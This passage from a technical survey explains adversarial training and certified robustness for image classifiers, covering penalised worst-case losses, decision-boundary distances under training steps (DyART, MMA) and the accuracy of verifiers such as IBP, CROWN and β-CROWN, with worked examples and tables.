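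For example, the loss $\frac{1}{2}\delta^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ has two maximisers, one at each end. Its curvature is 1. With $\gamma = 2$ the penalised loss is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^2 - \delta^2 = -\frac{1}{2}\delta^2$, and the only maximiser is $\delta = 0$.

We can see how the penalty affects training by adding a parameter $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^2 + \theta\delta$. Under the hard limit, the worst-case loss is $\frac{1}{2} + |\theta|$, which has a kink at $\theta = 0$, where the two worst perturbations tie. With the penalty, the maximiser is $\delta = \theta$ and the worst-case loss is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is smooth.

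### A safe step size

To guarantee descent for a step of definite size, one needs to know how fast the gradient of $\varphi_\gamma$ can change. Let $\beta$ bound the rate at which the gradient of the penalised loss changes, in $\theta$ and $\delta$ jointly. Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, prove that $\varphi_\gamma$ is smooth in the parameters with constant

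$$S = \beta + \frac{\beta^2}{\mu}.$$

The proof first bounds how far the maximiser moves. At the old maximiser the gradient in $\delta$ is zero, and changing the parameters by $\Delta\theta$ raises its norm to at most $\beta\|\Delta\theta\|$. By strong concavity, the gradient's norm at distance $r$ from the new maximiser is at least $\mu r$, so the maximiser moves by at most $\beta\|\Delta\theta\|/\mu$. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of $\varphi_\gamma$ is the parameter gradient at the maximiser. It changes by at most $\beta\|\Delta\theta\|$ because the parameters moved and by at most $\beta \cdot \beta\|\Delta\theta\|/\mu$ because the maximiser moved. The lemma is standard in min-max optimisation, and *Shuffling Gradient Descent-Ascent with Variance Reduction for Nonconvex-Strongly Concave Smooth Minimax Problems* (2024) gives the same constant in other notation.

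For any function with smoothness constant $S$, the descent lemma states that

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta - \eta\nabla\varphi_\gamma) \le \varphi_\gamma(\theta) - \eta\Big(1 - \frac{S\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\varphi_\gamma\|^2.$$

The guaranteed decrease is largest at $\eta = 1/S$, where it is $\|\nabla\varphi_\gamma\|^2/(2S)$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, $S$ is 6, so a step size of 1/6 lowers the penalised loss by at least a twelfth of the squared gradient norm.

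These constants are valid for the example with $\theta$. Such a step moves $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.417 and lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.087. This is a decrease of 0.038, while the lemma guarantees at least 0.021. Sinha and colleagues use separate bounds for the parameters, the input and their interaction, which gives $S = 1$ here. This value is exact, and a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum.

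As $\gamma$ comes down towards $\Lambda$, $\mu$ goes to zero and the safe step size vanishes with it.

The guarantee also holds for the mean of $\varphi_\gamma$ over a training set if the step uses the full gradient. Sinha and colleagues draw one example at a time, so the mean falls only in expectation, and only while its gradient is large compared with the sampling noise. They prove that over $T$ steps the average squared gradient norm shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, down to a floor that depends on how close the attack gets to the maximum.

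### A bound on the expected loss

The first link therefore holds for the penalised loss. Sinha and colleagues use this loss to derive a certificate that applies to a whole distribution of inputs rather than to individual inputs. The transport distance $W(P, Q)$ between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving inputs, where moving an input by $\delta$ costs $\frac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ and labels stay fixed. An adversary limited to a transport distance of $\rho$ can move every input by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, or move one input in a hundred ten times as far and leave the rest unchanged.

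Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the data and $P$ any distribution with $W(P, P_0) \le \rho$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] - \gamma\big(W(P, P_0) - \rho\big) \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma].$$

The first inequality holds because the bracket is not positive. The second holds because, under a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of transport, an adversary cannot do better than to move each input to the point that maximises its penalised loss.

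Since $P_0$ is unknown, the certificate uses $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{W(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\gamma(\theta; x_i) + \epsilon_n(t),$$

where $\epsilon_n(t)$ allows for the sampling error and covers all parameter values at once. A training step at fixed $\gamma$ changes only the middle term. If it lowers that term, the certificate improves by the same amount for every $\rho$.

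The true worst-case expected loss may still rise at some $\rho$, because the certificate is only an upper bound. On the training data, however, the bound is exact when $\rho$ equals $\hat\rho$, the average transport cost of the perturbations that the penalised adversary chooses. If $\rho$ is held at the value $\hat\rho$ had before the step, the true worst case starts equal to the old bound and ends no higher than the new one, which is lower, so the step reduces it. The sublevel-set argument for one input works the same way when $\varepsilon$ equals the boundary distance.

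In the example, $\hat\rho = 0.125$ at $\theta = 0.5$, and the worst-case expected loss at that budget is 0.375. The step of size 1/6 lowers that loss to 0.333, below the bound of 0.337. It also lowers $\hat\rho$ to 0.087, because the adversary gains less by moving when the loss is flatter. Sinha and colleagues call $\hat\rho$ the achieved level of robustness, but they also read a small value on test data as a sign of stability. Tracking $\hat\rho$ alone could make an improving network look worse.

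They concede that $\epsilon_n(t)$ may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. A version of the bound for a fixed set of test images does not include this term. In that version, the mean worst-case loss at size $\varepsilon$ is at most $\frac{1}{2}\gamma\varepsilon^2$ plus the mean of $\varphi_\gamma$ over those images.

### No radius for a single input

Both versions bound a mean, so neither gives a certified radius for any single input. Since every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, the adversary can make at most 14% of the predictions wrong when the mean worst-case loss is 0.1, but the certificate does not identify which ones.

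Adversarial training may also enlarge the margin for some inputs by shrinking it for others. Sinha and colleagues trained a small network to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, with 70% of the data inside. Their method pushed the boundary further outwards than clean training did, away from the majority inside and towards the points outside.

The same duality does yield a radius if one applies it to a single input. The worst-case loss at size $\varepsilon$ is at most $\varphi_\gamma + \frac{1}{2}\gamma\varepsilon^2$, and the input is safe while this stays below $\log 2$. That proves a radius of

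$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\log 2 - \varphi_\gamma)}{\gamma}}$$

whenever $\varphi_\gamma < \log 2$. For training on one input at fixed $\gamma$, every step that lowers $\varphi_\gamma$ enlarges this radius. The boundary need not have moved, though. Take a two-class linear classifier with one weight $a$, the input $x = -1$ and the margin loss $a(\delta - 1)$, so that the boundary distance is 1 for every positive $a$. With cross-entropy and $\gamma = 2$:

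| Weight $a$ | Largest curvature of the loss | $\varphi_\gamma$ | Proven radius | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 8.0 | none | 1 |

Up to $a = 4$, the certificate grows because its bound gets tighter. Under the hard limit, doubling the logits of a safe input always lowers the worst-case loss, but the last row shows that this can fail under the penalty. The penalised adversary can cross the boundary when the loss beyond it is high enough to outweigh the penalty, as it is at $a = 8$.

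The curvature column shows a weakness in the assumption $\gamma > \Lambda$, which must hold for all parameters that training visits even though training changes the curvature. In this example $\varphi_\gamma$ is lowest at $a = 4$, so gradient descent on $a$ leads there, passing about 2.8, beyond which strong concavity is no longer guaranteed. At $a = 4$ two perturbations, 0.04 and 1.96, tie exactly for worst.

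Other methods use curvature to certify individual inputs. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives a bound on the curvature of networks with differentiable activations and uses it to compute an $\ell_2$ certificate by convex optimisation. Under conditions that can be checked for each input, the method finds the nearest point on the decision boundary, so the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

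### ReLU networks and the size of the penalty

ReLU networks do not satisfy these assumptions because their gradient jumps at a kink, so no finite $\Lambda$ exists. A larger penalty does not help, because two ReLU units can produce the loss $|\delta|$, and $|\delta| - \frac{1}{2}\gamma\delta^2$ has two maximisers, $1/\gamma$ and $-1/\gamma$, for every $\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues recommend exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the flat half of a ReLU with an exponential curve that joins the other half without a kink.

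The squared $\ell_\infty$ norm is unsuitable as a penalty because it depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so it adds no curvature in directions that alter only the other pixels. Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic for this norm, but it lacks the convergence guarantee.

Even for ELU networks, the theory covers only fairly small perturbations. The unique maximiser has norm $\|\delta^*\| = \|\nabla_\delta \ell\|/\gamma$, so if $\gamma$ is large enough for concavity, the training perturbations are short where the loss is flat. On handwritten digits, whose average Euclidean norm is 9.21, Sinha and colleagues used $\gamma \approx 0.74$ and found the penalised loss strongly concave for 98% of the training images. At half that value, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They describe their method as a heuristic like any other when concavity fails, and it did worse than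 PGD training against large perturbations.

They suggest checking for concavity by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training image. This check is only approximate, since the loss may curve more sharply a short distance away. Proving concavity requires an upper bound on curvature over the whole region the adversary can reach. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes such bounds layer by layer for smooth networks. The bounds are differentiable, so training can also reduce them.

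### Smoothing the loss with noise

Averaging over random noise removes the kinks without changing the network. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the loss at each input with its mean over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. For the loss $|\delta|$, this mean has curvature at most $0.80/\sigma$, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ any $\gamma$ above 8 makes the maximiser unique.

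For any loss between 0 and $M$, including that of a ReLU network, they show that the averaged loss has curvature at most $2M/\sigma^2$. Their proof drops a factor equal to the number of pixels, but the result is correct, since treating one direction at a time gives a bound of about $0.48M/\sigma^2$. A $\gamma$ above this bound restores strong concavity, and it also restores the descent guarantee if the averaged loss is smooth in the parameters. The distributional certificate carries over too, with the noise counted as part of the transport.

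This requires a far larger $\gamma$ than they used. Most of their experiments have $\sigma = 0.1$, so the bound is $200M$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit unless it is clipped, and $M$ must be at least 0.69 if any noisy input is misclassified. The bound is then at least 139, or 33 with the sharper constant, whereas their penalties correspond to $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 10. The true curvature may be much lower than the bound, but the paper doesn't prove that it is.

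Yang and colleagues also used added noise to certify radii for individual inputs. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 66.9% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack of Euclidean size 0.92, compared with 32.5% for a network trained for stability under random noise. Yet the share of images with a certified radius was about the same for the two methods, or slightly lower for theirs. They attribute this to an unsuitable choice of $\gamma$. Part of the gap under attack may also come from PGD missing adversarial examples that exist. They concede that the loss on a single input is only "weakly associated" with its robustness.

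## One training step on a batch of images

Practitioners train image classifiers on a hundred or more images at a time, and none of the guarantees so far covers the networks they use, so a step's effect on each image's distance to the boundary has to be measured. Xu and colleagues measured it for a common image network and found that one step of adversarial training moved the boundary closer to almost three in ten of the images that were still within the attacker's reach.

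### The speed of the boundary

The measurement uses the gradient of the boundary distance from the sublevel-set section. Write $L_i$ for the margin loss of input $i$, $d_i$ for its distance and $\delta_i^*$ for the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. If the parameters move at the rate $\dot\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\dot d_i = \nabla_\theta d_i \cdot \dot\theta = -\frac{\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta, \delta_i^*) \cdot \dot\theta}{\|\nabla_\delta L_i(\theta, \delta_i^*)\|_q}.$$

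Xu and colleagues call this the speed of the boundary relative to the input. The denominator is positive, so the speed has the same sign as $-\nabla_\theta L_i \cdot \dot\theta$, the rate at which the update raises the logit margin at the nearest boundary point. That margin is zero before the update, so raising it makes the network classify the point correctly and moves the boundary farther from the input, while lowering it makes the network misclassify the point and moves the boundary closer.

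For the same increase in logit margin, the boundary moves farther where the logit margin falls more slowly with perturbation. Suppose an update raises the logit margin at the boundary point by 0.1. If the logit margin falls by 2 per unit of perturbation there, the boundary moves out by about 0.05. If it falls by only 0.5 per unit, the boundary moves out by about 0.2.

The formula holds for any small update. For an adversarial training step on a batch of $n$ images, it becomes

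$$\dot d_i = \frac{1}{n\,\|\nabla_\delta L_i(\theta, \delta_i^*)\|_q} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta, \delta_i^*) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell_j(\theta, \hat\delta_j),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the cross-entropy of image $j$ and $\hat\delta_j$ the perturbation that PGD found for it. The term with $j = i$ is the effect of training on the image itself. It can be negative, as examples A and B showed. The other $n - 1$ terms are side effects of training on other images, and they can outweigh it even if each is tiny. In a batch of 128, if the image's own term is 1 and the others average $-0.01$, the sum is $1 - 1.27 = -0.27$ and the boundary moves closer.

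Some images influence the step more than others. Ding and colleagues show that the gradient of the cross-entropy equals the gradient of the soft margin loss $S$, weighted by one minus the probability of the true class. If the network still assigns the true class a probability of 99% under attack, the image has a weight of 0.01. If the probability is only 10%, the weight is 0.9. In the two-input linear calculation, this imbalance moved the boundary closer to the safer input. If the same holds in a deep network, only images that are already far enough from the boundary would lose distance.

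### One step from two starting points

Xu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The adversary could change each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon = 8/255$, using 10 PGD steps per image. They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each image. Batch normalisation gives the network one decision boundary during training and another in use, which would make it unclear which boundary the speed refers to.

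The experiment started from two partly trained networks. One had been trained only on clean images, and its accuracy was 85% on clean images but 0% under attack. The other had gone through some adversarial training, and its accuracy was 75% on clean images and 42% under a 20-step PGD attack. The experiment applied one adversarial training step to each network on a batch of images, and computed the distance and speed for the images in the batch that the network classified correctly.

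In the first network, the boundary moved towards 28.8% of the images that were closer to it than $\varepsilon$, and in the second, towards 29.4%. These images were used to compute the step, and adversarial training is supposed to help them in particular. Giving vulnerable images large weights evidently does not protect every one of them.

The same thing happens at later steps. Xu and colleagues also trained a network adversarially from scratch and computed the share at every step after the tenth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The share declined over time but never reached zero.

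A negative speed could mean that either link failed. The image's worst-case loss may have risen because the step reduced the loss on other images instead, which would be a failure of the second link. Or the loss may have fallen while the boundary moved closer, as Ding and colleagues' theorem allows when $\varepsilon$ exceeds the distance. To tell which happened, we would need each image's worst-case loss before and after the step. In either case, a certificate equal to the boundary distance would shrink, but a looser one starts below that distance and could still grow.

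### How accurate the shares are

The distances are estimates from an attack called FAB, which repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and steps onto it, staying as near to the original image as it can. Any boundary point FAB finds gives an upper bound on the distance. An image measured as closer than $\varepsilon$ is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, apart from a small tolerance in locating the boundary. However, there may be a nearer boundary point that FAB did not find, and that point may move differently during the training step.

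Xu and colleagues kept only points that passed three checks. The logit margin had to be within 0.1 of zero, as in their check for the Euclidean norm. More than 90% of the pixel values that the perturbation changes by the full amount had to have a gradient of the right sign. More than 80% of the remaining pixel values had to have a gradient close to zero, because at a nearest point in the $\ell_\infty$ norm these values should not affect the logit margin. With 100 iterations of FAB, about 85% of the correctly classified images passed, and the shares cover only those images.

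The nearest boundary point can also change during a step. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They found large subspaces in which the boundary was only slightly farther away than at its closest point. Another part of the boundary could therefore become the nearest, and the distance could shrink even though the speed at the original point was positive.

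The size of the effect is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues based the shares on negative speeds and did not measure the distances again after the step. They scaled the speeds so that the largest had size 1, which hides how much distance the images lost. Each share comes from a single batch, and with 100 vulnerable images a share of 29% would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the true shares could be noticeably higher or lower. But a guarantee for every image requires a share of zero, and sampling error is unlikely to account for the whole 29%.

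### Training on the distances themselves

Xu and colleagues responded with a method called Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It starts with a few epochs of clean training, since only correctly classified images have a distance to enlarge. After that, it adds a cost on each image's distance to the clean cross-entropy:

$$h(d) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha d} \quad \text{if } d < r_0, \qquad h(d) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

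To save computation, it uses the distance to the soft boundary, and it takes the gradient at the nearest point on that boundary. A small step that lowers the total cost of the images below the threshold $r_0$ satisfies

$$\sum_i e^{-\alpha d_i}\, \dot d_i > 0.$$

So a weighted sum of the speeds must be positive, with more weight on images close to the boundary. Some individual speeds may still be negative.

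For the network trained only on clean images, most images in the batch had distances below 4/255. Among those images, DyART reduced the share with negative speed from 29.2% to 15.3%. Over a whole training run, DyART's share stayed below that of ordinary adversarial training but did not reach zero.

The gain in accuracy was smaller. The table gives results from Xu and colleagues for a larger network on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and MMA is Ding and colleagues' method.

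| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART, $\alpha = 3$ | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% |
| DyART, $\alpha = 0$ | 85.10% | 54.78% | 21.55% |

At 8/255, DyART gained 1.5 points over adversarial training. With group normalisation, which the speed measurements used, the gain was larger, from 46.27% to 50.03%. One DyART step took 1.17 seconds, compared with 0.53 for adversarial training, mainly because finding boundary points is slow.

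These gains probably do not come from giving priority to small distances. With $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, the weight $e^{-\alpha d}$ falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold. With $\alpha = 0$, all distances below the threshold have the same weight, and the accuracy at 8/255 is just as good. The last row of Xu and colleagues' results therefore suggests that MMA's low score has some cause other than treating all images alike, which is their criticism of it. DyART also divides each gradient by the local slope, as the formula for $\nabla_\theta d$ requires, and uses a threshold half as large as MMA's.

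Brooks and colleagues tested DyART's components separately on a smaller network, VGG-16. They started with Elsayed's method, which needs less computation and whose simplified gradient shortened the distance in example A, and added parts of DyART one at a time. The best of these hybrids had 49.26% accuracy against an improved version of PGD but only 0.13% against AutoAttack. Full DyART had 33.24% against AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 72.81%, compared with 89.24% for normal training. More precise distances alone did not help, so Brooks and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correct gradient of the distance. They report accuracies but not speeds, so their experiments do not test the shares of 28.8% and 29.4%.

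### Distances over a whole training run

A single step that shrinks some images' distances to the decision boundary would matter little if later steps restored them. Ding and colleagues estimated these Euclidean distances for 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch, using a 1,000-step attack. They compared PGD training at $\varepsilon = 2.5$ with MMA, which enlarges each distance until it reaches 3.0.

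Under both methods, most distances started close to zero and the average then grew. But under PGD training, many distances stayed near zero throughout while others grew beyond 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of the images had distances below 0.05 under PGD training, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Ding and colleagues conclude that PGD training enlarges the distances of images that are already fairly safe and neglects the hard ones. This agrees with their theorem, which gives no guarantee for an image whose distance is below $\varepsilon$.

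The 37.8% presumably also includes training images that the network gets wrong even without an attack, because the paper defines the distance of a misclassified image as zero. The results are histograms for each epoch, so they show how many images were close to the boundary but not whether any particular image had once been farther away.

Training can also fail for nearly all images at once. When Ding and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations with $\varepsilon = 24/255$ from the start, the network ended with 10.9% accuracy on clean images, about what it would get by labeling every image with the same one of the ten classes. When they instead raised $\varepsilon$ steadily from 0 to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, accuracy was 58.36% on clean images and 41.13% under attack at 8/255, compared with 10.34% for the first network under the same attack.

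They expected this from their theorem. But at 24/255 itself, the repaired network had 9.66% accuracy and the collapsed one 9.69%. An attack cannot change the output of a classifier that ignores its input, so such a classifier keeps its 10% accuracy at every $\varepsilon$. If it gives every class the same probability, its worst-case cross-entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, which may be lower than that of a useful network facing such a strong adversary. Training may therefore collapse partly because collapsing lowers the loss, and not only because some steps move the boundary the wrong way. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where training did not collapse, raising $\varepsilon$ gradually made almost no difference (46.19% accuracy under attack compared with 46.47%).

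### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' speed measurements or Ding and colleagues' distance tracking. Recent papers measure related quantities. Paiton and colleagues report that adversarial training increases boundary distances and flattens the boundary, although their abstract reads as if the distances shrank. They compare finished networks, so their results describe the outcome of training rather than its individual steps.

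In *ExGrad*, the closest recent work, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a step can lower the loss it was computed from and still reduce the logit margin of some attacked images. For every batch, their method takes small trial steps along three gradients, computed on clean images, on attacked images, and on attacked images after a harmful shift of the network's weights. It records how each trial step changes the logit margin of every attacked image, undoes the step, and then combines the gradients to raise these margins, especially the small ones. A setting, $R$, limits how unequally it may combine the gradients.

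This measures the response of each image to an actual step, but it does so at a fixed perturbation found by PGD and in units of logits. The results on CIFAR-10 show why that is no substitute for distance. Raising $R$ from 0.8 to 1.2 increased accuracy under PGD from 56.51% to 59.23% but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.25% to 49.96%. With more freedom to raise the logit margins at PGD's perturbations, the method produced a network that stronger attacks could fool on more images. (On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the setting of 0.8 did improve accuracy under AutoAttack, by 1.75 percentage points compared with using the third gradient alone.)

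Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared the logits of CIFAR-10 test images before and after a PGD attack. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the logits changed less for images on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed. Wang and Liu infer, without measuring distances, that the boundary lies closer to the images on which the attack succeeded. The result does show that an image may be easy to attack even if its logits change little.

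All the speeds and distances above were measured on training images, whereas certified accuracy is measured on test images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorising them. If so, extra distance around a training image need not carry over to similar new images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked test images late in training, for both PGD training and TRADES. A substantial share withstood a 20-move PGD attack when the network was most robust but not at the end of training, even though the network still classified the unaltered images correctly. In the run that Xu and colleagues tracked, accuracy under attack also became higher on training images than on test images, while the share of vulnerable training images with negative speed kept falling.

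## An adversarially trained network checked by a verifier

An adversarial training step can push the decision boundary away from an input but shrink the radius that a verifier proves. In that case, the fourth link fails even though the other three hold. Most verifiers analyze a simplified version of the network, and a step that improves the network can make the simplification less accurate. Because verifiers simplify in different ways, the same step can increase the radius one verifier proves and reduce the radius another proves.

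### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input feature and computes such limits for every unit, one layer at a time. If $c$ is the centre of the intervals and $r$ their half-width, a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ gives

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. Treating the difference between two logits as one more linear layer yields the certified logit margin. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

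Each of these rules is exact for a single unit. The bound becomes loose because the intervals treat the units as independent, although they all depend on the same perturbation. The bound therefore also covers combinations of values that no input produces.

A network with one input feature and two ReLU units is enough to show the consequences. Its logit margin is

$$m(x) = 1 + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(px + 2) - \mathrm{relu}(qx + 2), \qquad (p, q) = (0.5, 1.5).$$

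The unaltered input is $x = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so $x$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$. Both ReLU inputs stay positive over this range, so the formula simplifies to $m(x) = 3 + (2p - q)x = 3 - 0.5x$. The logit margin is smallest at $x = 1$, where it is 2.5.

IBP bounds the first unit between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 0.5 and 3.5, so its lower bound on the logit margin is $1 + 2 \cdot 1.5 - 3.5 = 0.5$. No input attains this bound, because the first unit equals 1.5 only at $x = -1$ and the second equals 3.5 only at $x = 1$.

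At the worst input, the derivatives of the logit margin are 2 with respect to $p$ and $-1$ with respect to $q$. An adversarial training step of size 0.1 on the margin loss gives $(p, q) = (0.7, 1.4)$. Now $2p - q = 0$, so the logit margin is 3 on the whole perturbation set, up from a worst case of 2.5. However, the new intervals run from 1.3 to 2.7 and from 0.6 to 3.4, so the IBP bound falls from 0.5 to $1 + 2 \cdot 1.3 - 3.4 = 0.2$.

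A smaller learning rate would not have prevented this. For $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 2, the true worst-case logit margin is $3 - |2p - q|$ and the IBP bound is $3 - 2p - q$. A step of size $\eta$ raises the true margin by $5\eta$ (until $2p$ reaches $q$) and lowers the IBP bound by $3\eta$. The step makes the network more robust by letting the two units cancel each other, and IBP cannot account for any cancellation.

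The certified radius shrinks too. Before the step, the decision boundary is at $x = 6$ and IBP certifies a radius of 1.2. After it, the logit margin is at least 1 for every $x$, so there is no decision boundary, but IBP certifies a radius of only 1.07.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for networks without ReLUs. With two layers of weights, the exact half-width of the output is $|W_2 W_1|\varepsilon$, whereas IBP computes $|W_2||W_1|\varepsilon$. The two are equal only if, for each input feature and each output, the products of weights along all paths connecting them have the same sign. In the example, this would require $p$ and $q$ to have opposite signs.

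### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used method of linear bound propagation, tracks how the units depend on each other. It starts from the difference between two logits and works backwards, substituting the formula for each layer until it has a lower bound that is linear in the input. The minimum of a linear function over a norm ball has an exact formula, the same one that gave the boundary distance for linear classifiers.

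The ReLUs are the only obstacle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain how the method deals with them. Let $l$ and $u$ be limits on a unit's input $z$ over the perturbation set. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU passes $z$ on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. Either way the unit is stable, and CROWN loses nothing. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

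$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With $l = -3$ and $u = 7$, the upper line equals 2.1 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0. Such gaps add up across units and layers.

Both units of the example are stable at $\varepsilon = 1$, before and after the step. CROWN therefore computes the logit margin as $3 + (2p - q)x$ and gives its exact worst cases, 2.5 before the step and 3 after it. The step enlarges the logit margin certified by CROWN but shrinks the one certified by IBP.

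CROWN is no longer exact at larger $\varepsilon$. The first unit becomes unstable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2/p$, and the training step lowers this threshold from 4 to 2.86 by raising $p$. Beyond the threshold, the lower line with $\alpha = 1$ allows negative outputs from the unit, which a ReLU cannot produce. As a result, CROWN's certified radius falls from 5 to 3.57, even though its bound at $\varepsilon = 1$ has improved. With the best $\alpha$ at each radius, the certified radius still falls from 5.06 to 3.90.

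### Branch and bound

Most exact verifiers, also called complete verifiers, use branch and bound. If a quickly computed bound fails to prove safety, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into one part where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The unit is linear in each part, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier then splits any part that it still cannot prove safe. Once it has split every unstable unit, no approximation is left. This can take a long time, because $n$ unstable units can lead to $2^n$ parts.

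For the network after the training step, CROWN cannot prove safety at $\varepsilon = 4$ until the inputs are split once, by the sign of the first unit's input $0.7x + 2$. Where this is negative, $x$ is below $-2.86$, so the second unit's input is negative too. Both units then output zero, and the logit margin is exactly 1. Where it is nonnegative, the first unit is linear, and CROWN's bound is again 1.

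The proof works only if the verifier uses the condition that defines each part. If it set the first unit to zero but still let $x$ range up to 4, the bound would be $1 - 7.6 = -6.6$. Plain CROWN cannot include such conditions, so earlier verifiers relied on slow linear-programming solvers. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, adds each condition to the linear bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ and improves the multipliers by gradient ascent. Every nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound, so the proof is sound whenever the search stops. β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

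| Method | Proven logit margin at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | 2.5 → 3 | 6 → unlimited |
| CROWN, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.5 → 3 | 5 → 3.57 |
| IBP | 0.5 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 1.07 |

### Certified accuracy after PGD training

A ratio that Mao and colleagues call tightness measures how much IBP loses on real networks. It is the exact half-width of the output interval divided by the half-width that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the two-unit example, the training step lowers the tightness from 0.2 to 0.

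Cancellation between units is normal in wide networks, because random weights have mixed signs. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 units between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 after PGD training at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and 0.007 at 8/255, so IBP's intervals were roughly 1,000 and 140 times too wide. They measured tightness for perturbations too small to switch any ReLU on or off. Networks of the same design trained to minimise the IBP bound reached 0.803 and 0.977.

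In a smaller network trained at many values of $\varepsilon$, the choice of $\varepsilon$ for PGD training barely affected tightness. Stronger adversarial training therefore does not make a network easier for IBP to verify. These networks were measured only after training, so the results do not show how often a single training step lowers the IBP bound, as one did in the example.

Better verifiers recover much of the loss on small networks. Wang and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on 200 images each. The share of images that are truly robust lies between the values in the last two columns.

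| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Proven by CROWN | Proven by β-CROWN | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 1.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, network A | 2/255 | 35.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, network B | 2/255 | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

For the digit network, the certified accuracy is 1.0% or 70.5% depending on the verifier, with the same weights and images. A method based on semidefinite programming had reached 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN averaged 21 seconds. The remaining gap of 18.5 percentage points for network B could consist of images that are safe but hard to verify, or of images with adversarial examples that PGD missed.

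### Unstable units

The number of unstable units largely determines how long a complete verifier needs. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) changed how they trained a small digit classifier and measured the effect on a complete verifier. They started with PGD training at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and added one measure at a time:

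| Training | Average unstable ReLUs per image | Accuracy under PGD | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 1,518 | 95.04% | 19% |
| + penalty on the absolute size of weights | 505 | 95.25% | 82.17% |
| + removing very small weights | 503 | 95.38% | 89.13% |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| + stability loss | 101 | 95.13% | 94.33% |

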